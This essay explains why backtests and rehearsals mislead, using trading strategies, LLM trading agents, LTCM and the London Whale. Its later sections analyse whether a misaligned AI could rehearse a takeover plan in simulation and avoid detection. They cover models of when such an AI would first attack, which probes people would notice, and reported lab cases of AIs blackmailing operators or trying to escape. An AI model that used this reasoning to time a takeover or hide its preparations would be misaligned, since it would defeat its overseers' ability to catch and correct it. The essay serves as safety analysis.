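A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but luck can make its backtest look better or worse. Over *y* years of data, the measured ratio has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√*y*, or about 0.45 for five years. A researcher who tries many strategies and keeps the best one is therefore subject to the optimiser's curse. According to the investment researcher LeCompte's summary of *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), testing 45 worthless strategies on five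 years of data is enough to produce a best Sharpe ratio of about 1. The highest of 45 standard normal draws averages about 2.2, and 2.2 × 0.45 is about 1.

The same arithmetic gives the figures for other numbers of tries:

| Worthless strategies tried | Average Sharpe ratio of the best one, with five years of data | Years of data at which the best one averages 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
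| 45 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2 | 24 |

The table treats the strategies as independent, but a thousand small variations on one idea would count as far fewer independent strategies. Still, a computer can easily try a million variations, while nobody can produce another 20 years of market history on demand. A robotics team that doubts its simulator, by contrast, can record more data that afternoon.

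An investor who knew the number of tries could allow for it, but Bailey and colleagues say that analysts rarely report it. They also show that the chosen strategy can lose money if prices tend to return to their usual level after drifting away from it, because the luck that made the strategy look good then tends to reverse.

In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), Thomas Wiecki and three colleagues tested how well backtests predicted the later results of 888 trading strategies. They compared backtests covering 2010 to 2015 with performance from June 2015 to February 2016. LeCompte reports in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* that backtest results explained only 1–2% of the variation in later results, and that higher annual returns in the backtest went with slightly lower returns afterwards.

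The later period was so short that even unbiased backtests would have predicted it poorly. If the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, luck over five years of backtest data and about eight months of later trading would still have reduced the explained share of variation in later performance to about 8%. The observed 1–2% is lower, but it does not show that backtests contain almost no information. The study's more informative result is that strategies whose authors had run more backtests later fell further short of their backtested performance, as the optimiser's curse predicts.

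### Language models that remember the test

A language model can do well in a backtest if its training text includes news written after the test period, because that news may reveal which shares went up. Researchers call this leakage, and it did not affect older trading programs. It can improve the model's results even if the model cannot reproduce a single price, as long as the training text included many articles about a company's later success.

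*Profit Mirage* (2025) compared trading agents on NASDAQ-100 shares in two periods with similar market conditions. The models' training data covered the first period, in the middle of 2021, but ended before the second, the latter half of 2024. Every agent based on a language model did significantly worse in the later period. TradingAgents, a multi-agent system, seemed to suffer less from leakage than others, but its Sharpe ratio still fell by 55.68%.

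Six months is a very short test, since luck alone gives a Sharpe ratio measured over that period a standard deviation of about 1.4. One agent's decline would therefore mean little. All of them declined, which is better evidence, but they were trading the same shares and could all have had the same bad luck.

FinSABER, a 2025 benchmark, re-ran published strategies over two decades and more than 100 shares and other assets. Their reported advantages shrank substantially in these longer tests, according to *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026). Leakage is one likely reason. Another is survivorship bias, because in some earlier tests researchers chose companies that are still successful today and so left out the ones that went bankrupt.

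An agent can also make money without skill when the whole market rises. Traders call the part of a return that comes from following the market "beta" and the part that comes from better choices "alpha". *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) cites a study of Chinese shares in which most of the agents' earnings came from the market and from broad styles of investing.

Researchers usually divide their data by date to hide later data from an agent. However, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a review of 18 studies, points out that the dates alone do not establish what an agent could find out. The agent might learn about later events from its training, its stored memories or a search tool.

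Rehearsal on past market data is fast but unreliable, because a model may have already read about the days it is tested on. Only live trading rules this out completely. In live arenas such as LiveTradeBench, agents trade on prices and news as they arrive. But researchers cannot repeat a live test or quickly collect more data. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of live trading for its results to stand two standard deviations above zero, and by then the model would be long out of date.

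### Value at risk

Traders also use past prices to estimate how much they might lose. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. If a portfolio's one-day 95% VaR is $100 million, it should lose more than that on about five trading days in 100, but VaR does not indicate how much more.

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, calculated this figure by applying past market movements to its current holdings. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the bank looked at the previous 264 trading days and averaged the losses on the worst 33. When daily results follow a bell curve, the average loss on the worst eighth of days almost exactly equals the loss exceeded on 5% of days. The bank stated in its annual report that the method assumes past changes in market values represent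 what could happen in the immediate future.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. It had about $4.8 billion of capital at the start of 1998, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. In a typical trade, it bought one bond and bet against a nearly identical one that cost slightly more, expecting the two prices to converge. The price gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile, and held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of its own. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the value of the assets would wipe out its capital. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) treats excessive borrowing as the main policy issue the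 case raised.

The fund's trades looked safe partly because they were spread over many countries and markets, which had not usually lost money together. The benefit of spreading trades depends heavily on their correlation. Suppose a fund has 100 trades, each with a daily standard deviation of $1 million, and the correlation between any two is ρ. The standard deviation of the total, in millions of dollars, is

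√(100 + 9,900ρ).

This comes to $10 million if the trades are unrelated, $33 million if ρ is 0.1, and $84 million if ρ is 0.7. The individual trades are no riskier in the last case than in the first. The fund also assumed it could sell its holdings if it had to without moving prices much.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt. Investors around the world sold whatever was risky or hard to trade and bought the safest government bonds. LTCM had bet the other way in many markets, so the price gaps it expected to close all widened at once. Other funds and banks had copied its trades, and as they sold to limit their losses, they widened the gaps further. LTCM's own holdings were so large that selling them would have made its losses worse.

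Roger Lowenstein's history of the fund, *When Genius Failed* (2000), reports that, according to its models, the fund was unlikely to lose more than $35 million in one day. On 21 August the fund lost $553 million, almost 16 times as much, and over the month it lost nearly $2 billion. In September the Federal Reserve organised a rescue in which 14 banks and securities firms put in about $3.6 billion.

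LTCM could have checked some of this beforehand. It knew its own size and could have compared its holdings with normal daily trading volume. It could also have learned from records of earlier crises that correlations can jump, a danger that Edwards (2019), in *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, describes as a safe position turning out to be highly risky in a crisis. But those records came from markets without LTCM and its imitators. To learn how many others held the same trades, the fund would have needed to see its competitors' private positions.

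### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need elsewhere. Its London group traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies are likely to repay their debts. In January 2012 the Chief Investment Office's value at risk (VaR) passed its limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. The bank raised its limit to $140 million for about a week to give the office time to introduce a new VaR model, and did not order the traders to reduce their positions.

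The bank had a reasonable case for a new model. Its designer, Patrick Hagan, told Senate investigators that the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year, when 12 or 13 such days would have been normal. If days are independent, the chance of that happening with an accurate model is a few in a million. But the traders also wanted a lower VaR. Hagan's boss, who oversaw the trading, had asked him for the model and pressed him to finish it quickly, and emails show that staff expected it to end the breach.

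The bank normally runs a new model beside the old one for several months. This time its reviewers did only limited back-testing, because the office lacked the data for more. They noticed that Hagan was entering numbers into spreadsheets by hand and asked for an automated system. They approved the model without waiting for that system, which nobody ever built. The bank's own inquiry later found some evidence that pressure from the office had made the reviewers more willing to overlook such flaws.

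The new model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million for the same positions. Staff had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million to match, but the bank left it at $95 million, and the traders used the extra capacity. The net face value of their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

Part of the reduction came from a spreadsheet mistake. The formula for how much a rate had changed should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, according to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10/210, or 4.8%. The mistake always halves the result, and the bank's inquiry thought this had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. Working through one row by hand would have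 exposed the mistake, and asking why the VaR had halved might have too. Hagan said his model usually gave results about 20% lower than the old one, and he was very surprised when investigators told him about the 50% drop.

Even with the formula corrected, VaR would have been a poor guide to the losses that followed. It measured one day's loss in an ordinary market, and the danger was a long series of losses on positions too large to sell. In late February, another of the bank's models estimated the worst loss over a year of severe market stress at $6.3 billion. A risk manager called the numbers "garbage". The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The close match is partly luck, because the model was estimating a loss that should have had only a 1% chance, and credit markets in 2012 were fairly calm. But the model correctly showed that the portfolio had become far more dangerous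 as it grew.

The traders had also begun to affect the prices they depended on. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that they had to keep trading in volume to prop up the value of what they already held. On 1 March the head of the London office wrote that if they had to shrink the portfolio, they would "not be able to defend our positions". They also used flattering prices to value the portfolio. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but using the midpoint of market prices would have put the losses at $593 million. So the bank's managers received a distorted account of the real results that could have corrected the model. There were still many signs of trouble, as the office exceeded its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

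### Plans that change the market they were tested on

A backtest assumes that a trader could have bought at the recorded price, but that price came from a market without the trader's order in it. Suppose a strategy finds shares that are about to rise by 0.5%, and every $1 million it buys pushes its own average purchase price up by 0.01%. If it buys *x* million dollars' worth and sells at the expected price, its profit in millions is

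*x* × (0.5% − 0.01% × *x*).

The backtest leaves out the second term.

| Size of the trade | Profit in the backtest | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $5,000 | $4,900 |
| $25 million | $125,000 | $62,500 |
| $50 million | $250,000 | $0 |
| $100 million | $500,000 | −$500,000 |

A real trial with $1 million would seem to confirm the backtest, because ordinary price movements would hide a difference of $100. A few trades of $10 million or $20 million, which traders do make and study, would give a usable estimate of the effect on price if that effect grows steadily with size. But LTCM could have sold a few bonds in the calm of 1997 without learning what it would cost to sell many in August 1998, when many other investors were selling too.

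Other people's reactions are harder to estimate. If a share has reliably dipped on Mondays and recovered on Tuesdays, buying on Monday will look profitable in a backtest. The pattern is real, but once enough traders act on it, their buying removes the dip.

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can disappear when a government changes its policy to take advantage of it. The pattern partly reflects how people behaved under the old policy, and they may behave differently under the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In several countries, for instance, unemployment had tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But if workers and firms come to expect the extra inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. In the 1970s many countries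 had high inflation and high unemployment together.

Lucas's critique applies to any rehearsal that relies on records of people, including the simulated customers described earlier. More data from before a policy change does not help, however accurate it is. A better model would represent what people want and know, so that it could predict how they would respond to a new policy. Economists have tried to build such models ever since, but the models depend on assumptions about people that may be wrong.

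The critique applies much less when a plan is too small or too well hidden for anyone to react to it. A trader with $1 million in a large market can usually assume their trades won't affect prices, just as engineers planning a Mars landing can assume the lander won't change the atmosphere. Backtests are therefore most trustworthy for plans that have very little effect on the market.

### What regulators expect of a bank's models

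The main American guidance on testing bank models dated from April 2011, so it was in place when JPMorgan approved its new VaR model. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the regulator of national banks, published as *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

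The new guidance describes good practice and is not binding. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor handling of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Binding rules do cover the models banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. At the time of the London Whale, those rules required banks to get the regulator's written approval before using such a model and to have it validated independently of its developers.

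According to the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before they first use it. That means examining its assumptions and data, comparing its results with real outcomes, for example by back-testing, and continuing to monitor it as markets change. The people who challenge a model should have enough expertise to understand it, independence to be objective, and influence to get it changed. JPMorgan's reviewers spotted the spreadsheets, so they apparently had the expertise, but they seem to have lacked the influence.

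The guidance allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided that the bank considers the model's limitations and sets suitable controls, such as limits on use. The London traders would surely have called their need urgent, and a $70 million limit would have been one such control.

The guidance covers a bank's ordinary statistical trading models, including VaR models, because they use statistical theory, but it doesn't cover simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing fast, so a language model making the same trades is currently outside it. Banks must decide for themselves how to control such systems. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* reports that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on them.

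## Whether an AI that rehearses would still fail in view

Most of the planners described so far could ask for help, repeat a test in the open and admit failure. A misaligned AI with a plan that people would want to stop could not safely do any of this. The hopeful argument is that such an AI would have to learn by acting where people could see it. That argument would fail if the AI could get the facts it lacked from rehearsal. It would also fail if the AI could tell from rehearsal when it was ready, because its first real attempt might then succeed.

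### Working out what to do from the rules

One argument for rehearsal is that an agent that already knows how an environment works doesn't need to practise in it. On this view, skill is knowing which action tends to work in a given environment for a given goal. The environment and the goal determine that action, so an agent that knows both can work it out by thinking. For example, someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe and heard the rules again could see without playing that the centre is a good first move, because it lies on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner lies on three and an edge on two.

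In tic-tac-toe, a computer can check every position. In a larger game, the rules still determine the best move, but finding it may take more searching than anyone can do. KataGo had the exact rules of Go and still misjudged loops of stones, a weakness that another program was able to find in simulation. A more capable AI would search better, but it might still be unable to tell which possibilities it had missed.

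The bigger difficulty is that the argument depends on the agent knowing E. Its defenders accept that the rules of most real situations aren't given in advance, and that trial and error is often the easiest way to learn them. But they say it can't be the only way, because people have learned to cope with dangers where a mistake is fatal. The Mars landings support this, though they relied on data from earlier missions. The argument therefore removes the need for practice once an AI has the facts, but it doesn't settle how the AI would get them.

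### Getting more out of the same facts

An AI might also draw better conclusions than people do from incomplete facts. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) divides expertise into recognising patterns and mentally simulating what will happen. A firefighter lifting someone out of an awkward spot, for example, may first picture several ways of attaching the harness and check each for dangerous strain. The psychologist Gary Klein estimated that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Sotala expects that an AI with enough computing power could handle far more.

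Some evidence suggests that a modest improvement in forecasting would matter. In a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on a given date, the best forecasters scored 0.25 in the first year and the others 0.37, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Those scores are roughly equivalent to giving the right answer a 65% chance every time and a 57% chance, respectively. The best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, and they beat professional analysts who had classified data. This suggests that a planner can predict a good deal from public records and careful thought.

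But these people were predicting events, which is easier than making an untried plan work. A simulation can also leave out something that matters. In one of Sotala's own examples, a professor simulated Poland's move from socialism to a market economy using inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His forecasts were fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than predicted because the government was less ruthless about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. His model did not include the government's caution, which he could add after seeing its effect on the real economy.

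Sotala also stresses that expertise needs feedback. Weather forecasters and test pilots become skilled because they soon find out when they are wrong. Long experience helps stockbrokers and intelligence analysts much less, because they often don't find out. An AI could get plenty of feedback from ordinary forecasting work, which nobody would find suspicious, but its record at predicting ordinary events might be a poor guide to how well it could predict the results of an unprecedented plan.

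### Where the data would come from

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that simulation can't replace real data because nobody can build a realistic simulation without collecting the data first. Sarah Constantin writes in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer doubts the AI industry will eventually build minds as intelligent as people's, but she still thinks that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it.

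Readers of Understanding AI used a rocket as the main example in a long exchange. Nobody can simulate a launch atom by atom, so engineers have to simplify, and they learn whether they simplified correctly by comparing the simulation with a real launch. The simulation may also differ from the actual rocket because a supplier sent a part that doesn't match its specifications.

The reply in the same exchange is that people get new skyscraper designs right the first time, without first building prototypes and watching them collapse, because they use records of what earlier engineers learned. An AI could use those records too, and it could inspect a part before relying on it. On this view, if more data can cut the number of tests from ten to one, it is hard to see why it could never cut the number to zero.

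Both sides are right about their own example. A new skyscraper may have a shape nobody has built before, but steel, concrete and wind behave much as they did in the last one, so the records cover the conditions that determine whether it stands. Decades of records also existed for supersonic parachutes, but the ones that tore in NASA's tests were a new design operating outside the conditions those records covered. A planner can do without real-world tests when a plan is new only in ways that don't affect the outcome, but the planner has to identify those ways correctly.

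The reader who brought up skyscrapers also raises a stronger objection to the hopeful argument. An AI could still need some real-world tests, as long as they were so few and so quick that people could not respond in time.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some facts are out of reach even for a planner with perfect knowledge of the rules. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers an idealised table with three round disks near the top, where the player wants the ball to bounce between the disks for as long as possible. There is no friction or slope, and the only thing left to calculate is geometry:

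1. Imagine two balls that set off side by side towards a disk of radius *r*, with their paths a tiny distance δ apart.
2. The disk is curved, so the balls strike it where its surface faces slightly different ways. The difference is an angle of at least δ/*r*.
3. Each ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, which doubles the difference. Their paths now diverge by at least 2δ/*r*.
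4. The next disk is at least a distance *d* away. By the time the balls get there, they are at least 2*d*δ/*r* apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2*d*/*r*. With realistic sizes, *r* = 2 centimetres and *d* = 5 centimetres, the factor is 5. A prediction becomes useless once the error is as large as the radius of a disk, because the ball may then miss the disk.

| Precision of the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 centimetres |
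|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | about 2 |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | about 6 |
| Width of an atom | about 12 |

Making the measurement a thousand times more precise adds only about four bounces to the prediction. A player cannot go far beyond the last row, even with more intelligence or a faster computer, because quantum mechanics sets a limit. Measuring the ball's position more exactly than the width of an atom makes its speed less certain, so the prediction fails after a similar number of bounces.

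The same calculation applies wherever small differences keep multiplying, as they do in the weather. It shows that some rehearsals are useless beyond a certain point in time, however good the simulator is, but a plan may not have to depend on what happens after that point.

### Plans that avoid the unpredictable part

Good pinball players rarely need to predict twelve bounces, because they keep the ball where its path is predictable. As Heninger describes, they catch it on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. Similarly, people build roofs that work whatever the weather. People reached the Moon in an equally chaotic world, so chaos alone doesn't show that a capable planner would fail.

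A planner can also control something it can't predict. A double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough can hold it upright. The capsule carrying the Curiosity rover steered by the deceleration it measured, so it coped with Martian air that its designers had predicted wrongly. But this kind of steering usually means observing and correcting while the plan is under way, where people may see the corrections.

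Nobody seems to have measured how often a plan can avoid the unpredictable part, which is probably the most important unknown here. Suppose a plan has ten stages, and each has a 90% chance of offering a route that avoids anything unpredictable. About 35% of such plans would then have such a route at every stage. A planner that can consider ten unrelated plans would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of these.

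Having many plans helps less if the plans are related. If every plan has to pass through the same stage, and there is only a 50% chance that a predictable route through that stage exists, then even a million plans give at most a 50% chance that one of them is predictable throughout. Similarly, an expert pinball player could no longer rely on the ramps if the only way to score were to bounce the ball between the disks.

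For a plan that people would want to stop, the shared stage may be their response to it. In the cases so far, people's responses were often the hardest thing to rehearse. Customers in Anthropic's shop changed tactics, and other investors copied Long-Term Capital Management's trades and then sold. An AI would naturally look for a plan that works whatever people do. Such plans exist when one side is far stronger than the other, but to become that strong, the AI would first have to take many real actions while people could still object.

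### When the first attempt would come

A planner also has to decide when to stop rehearsing and act. Some people who worry about AI expect its first serious attempt to seize control to come late and to succeed. They argue that an AI may gradually get better at carrying out a plan, hiding its intentions and judging its chances. But if it learns to hide its intentions and judge its chances before it can carry out the plan, it will know that it would fail and won't try. They compare this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until enough of the crew is with them, so the captain gets no warning from small, failed mutinies.

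The comparison assumes that the AI can judge its chances well. If it judges them by rehearsing, the optimiser's curse will tend to make it act too soon, unless it knows how wrong its simulator usually is about plans of that kind.

titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argues that even a few bad judges would be enough to give the game away. The name comes from a video in which a player of an online game charges in before his team is ready and gets everyone killed. In titotal's model, 1,000 AIs are secretly planning to take over. Each needs ten years of preparation to have a good chance, but none of them knows this, so each makes its own estimate. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two, and each AI acts when its own estimate runs out.

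Most of the estimates are reasonable, but the first attack comes from the AI with the lowest estimate. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, putting it at 3.5 years here. In titotal's simulations, the most common time for the first attack was about 3.8 years, long before any AI was ready. With only ten AIs, it was 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three, there is a one in eight chance that all of them wait the full ten years.

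titotal also tried a version in which developers release better AIs over five years. The preparation an AI needs falls from ten years to one, and the estimates become more accurate. The median first attack came after 1.7 years, from an early AI whose estimate was 7.6 years too short. The AIs did win in one variant, where releases stretched over 50 years and the preparation time fell from 100 years to one. Even the overconfident early AIs were then still preparing when much better ones arrived. When the starting figure was 70 years, the first attack was premature again.

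The model is deliberately simple, and titotal accepts that it fails if an AI improves so fast that it goes from harmless to unstoppable almost at once. It also depends on the AIs making their mistakes independently. Copies of one AI share a world model and therefore its blind spots. To see how much this matters, suppose each estimate is

10 + 2 × (√ρ × *Z* + √(1 − ρ) × *εᵢ*) years,

where *Z* is an error that all the AIs share, *εᵢ* is an error particular to one AI, and both follow a standard bell curve. The spread of each estimate is still two years, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them.

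| Correlation between estimates | Average time of the first attack | Chance that nobody attacks before year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (titotal's model) | 3.5 years | practically none |
| 0.5 | 5.4 years | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.0 years | 14% |
| 0.99 | 9.4 years | 37% |
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |

An early attack is still very likely at a correlation of 0.5. 1,000 AIs behave like one only when the correlation is close to 1. It is uncertain how alike real AIs would be. Copies of the same model can reach different estimates if they have seen different information. But a Go program with a different kind of network had the same weakness as KataGo, so separately built AIs that train in similar ways may share more weaknesses than expected.

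Shared errors also change what an early failure would look like. If the shared error is optimistic, a great many AIs act too soon at about the same time, which would be hard to miss but perhaps also hard to contain. If it is pessimistic, people see nothing for more than ten years and then face AIs that are better prepared than they needed to be.

The model leaves out the case in which the simulator omits something the plan depends on. Waiting doesn't help in that case. An AI could prepare for the full ten years, judge itself ready and still fail, just as the Schiaparelli lander failed after thousands of simulated descents. The failure would be visible, but after ten years of preparation it could do far more damage than a clumsy early attempt.

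A cautious AI could allow for its own errors. If all 1,000 AIs knew their estimates had a standard deviation of two years, each could wait an extra 6.5 years, and the first attack would come at about the right time on average. But waiting is risky, because people might shut the AI down or replace it with a newer one. titotal expects at least some AIs to accept poor odds rather than wait, and thinks weaker ones may be the most desperate because they have the least time before something replaces them.

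### How many AIs the plan needs

An AI acting against people's wishes gets few chances to learn from failure. People who work on AI safety often say that humanity has to get the "first critical try" right, meaning the first time an AI could take over if it chose to. The AI's first serious attempt is similarly critical, because people who catch it may not let it try again. It would have to plan without a full trial beforehand, as engineers do for a Mars landing.

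An AI that could succeed alone would depend only on its own judgement, but if several had to act together, each would also have to predict the others, and one that acted early could expose the rest. People would have more time to respond if irreversible harm took many separate attempts spread over months, because they could deal with one attempt before the next began.

An early failure might also prompt other AIs to act, so the warning could come at the same time as the danger it warned of. The other AIs might expect a crackdown and decide they had to act before it came, or they might see that people were distracted and think their own chances had improved. titotal also predicts something like this.

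### Which real steps people would notice

Rehearsal affects what people see by changing how many real steps a plan takes and how conspicuous each step is. Suppose people have a fixed chance of noticing any one step and recognising it for what it is. If the steps are independent, the chance that they recognise at least one is:

| Chance of recognising a single step | 300 steps | 30 steps | 3 steps |
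|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 96% | 27% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 88% |

How much rehearsal lowers the chance that people notice an AI's attempts depends on which real-world steps it removes. Cutting 300 steps to three lowers that chance greatly if each step is a minor measurement, but only slightly if each is a full attempt that people have an even chance of recognising. A simulator can easily replace repeated practice, but it is much worse at replacing the last trial, which shows whether the simulator was right.

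The steps are not really independent, either. Once people recognise one suspicious act, they will look harder for others, but if they explain it away as a fault, they may well do the same with the next.

A probe tends to look like a failed attempt when it resembles the plan itself, for example by taking place at nearly full scale, needing access that nobody has granted, or doing some damage. Two robots broke during the ASAP project's recordings, which anyone in the room would have noticed. If people make the same measurement every day for other reasons, the probe tends to look like ordinary activity. An onlooker who sees someone weigh an object or look up a law learns almost nothing about why that person wants to know.

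Asking people questions falls somewhere in between. In an exchange with readers of Understanding AI, Lee points out that much useful knowledge is scattered across a company, and that workers couldn't put some of it into words. If employees all began to get oddly specific questions from a stranger, he argues, the company would probably work out what was happening and tell them to stop answering. A reader replied that large organisations fall for fraudulent emails all the time. Both happen, and which is more likely presumably depends on whether employees tell each other about the questions.

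Small tests cannot reveal some facts. For example, nobody can find out how an alarmed public will react without alarming it. A plan against people's wishes may depend most on facts like these, and the AI would then have to guess them or test them for the first time during the attempt.

People have already caught some attempts in laboratory tests. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions AIs that tried to blackmail their operators or escape from their servers. Researchers had set up these situations and were watching, so the cases do not show how many quieter attempts people would miss elsewhere, or whether rehearsal would have helped the AIs succeed.

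### Whether people would understand what they saw

Detecting a failure helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. The website If Anyone Builds It gives reasons to doubt that they would. It states that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." On this view, any AI that fails clumsily enough to serve as a warning is much less capable than the one to worry about. An AI company could then present the failure as a reason to build a smarter model that would not make the same mistake.

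The first part of that claim needs more support than it gets. An AI certain to succeed would give no warning, but great intelligence does not guarantee success. An AI might reason far better than people and still have a simulator that omits something. For the claim to hold, a superintelligence would have to know the limits of its own model, or be so powerful that the gaps made no difference.

Even if an AI failed in view, its developers might not learn the right lesson. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could then fix the design. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually can't trace the cause, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. If the AI misbehaved because of a flaw in a secret plan, the failure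 could look like an ordinary malfunction, and retraining might stop the behaviour without removing the goal behind it.

titotal thinks this matters less, because the public would react strongly to any deaths that an AI caused, whether from malice or stupidity. One failed attack might lull people into thinking that AI was harmless, but a run of increasingly competent ones would not. The example he gives is the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades.

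If Anyone Builds It makes a different point with the same attacks, noting that the United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. The website also cites the COVID pandemic. Scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started it, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous was still going on largely unrestricted in August 2025.

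People would probably respond to a visible failure on a large scale, but perhaps by addressing whatever already worried them. If they blamed a malfunction or a careless user, another AI with similar goals could carry on preparing. It might also be better informed, because news reports and official inquiries would describe what the first AI had tried and where its plan had failed. The second AI could add that to its simulator without taking any risk itself.
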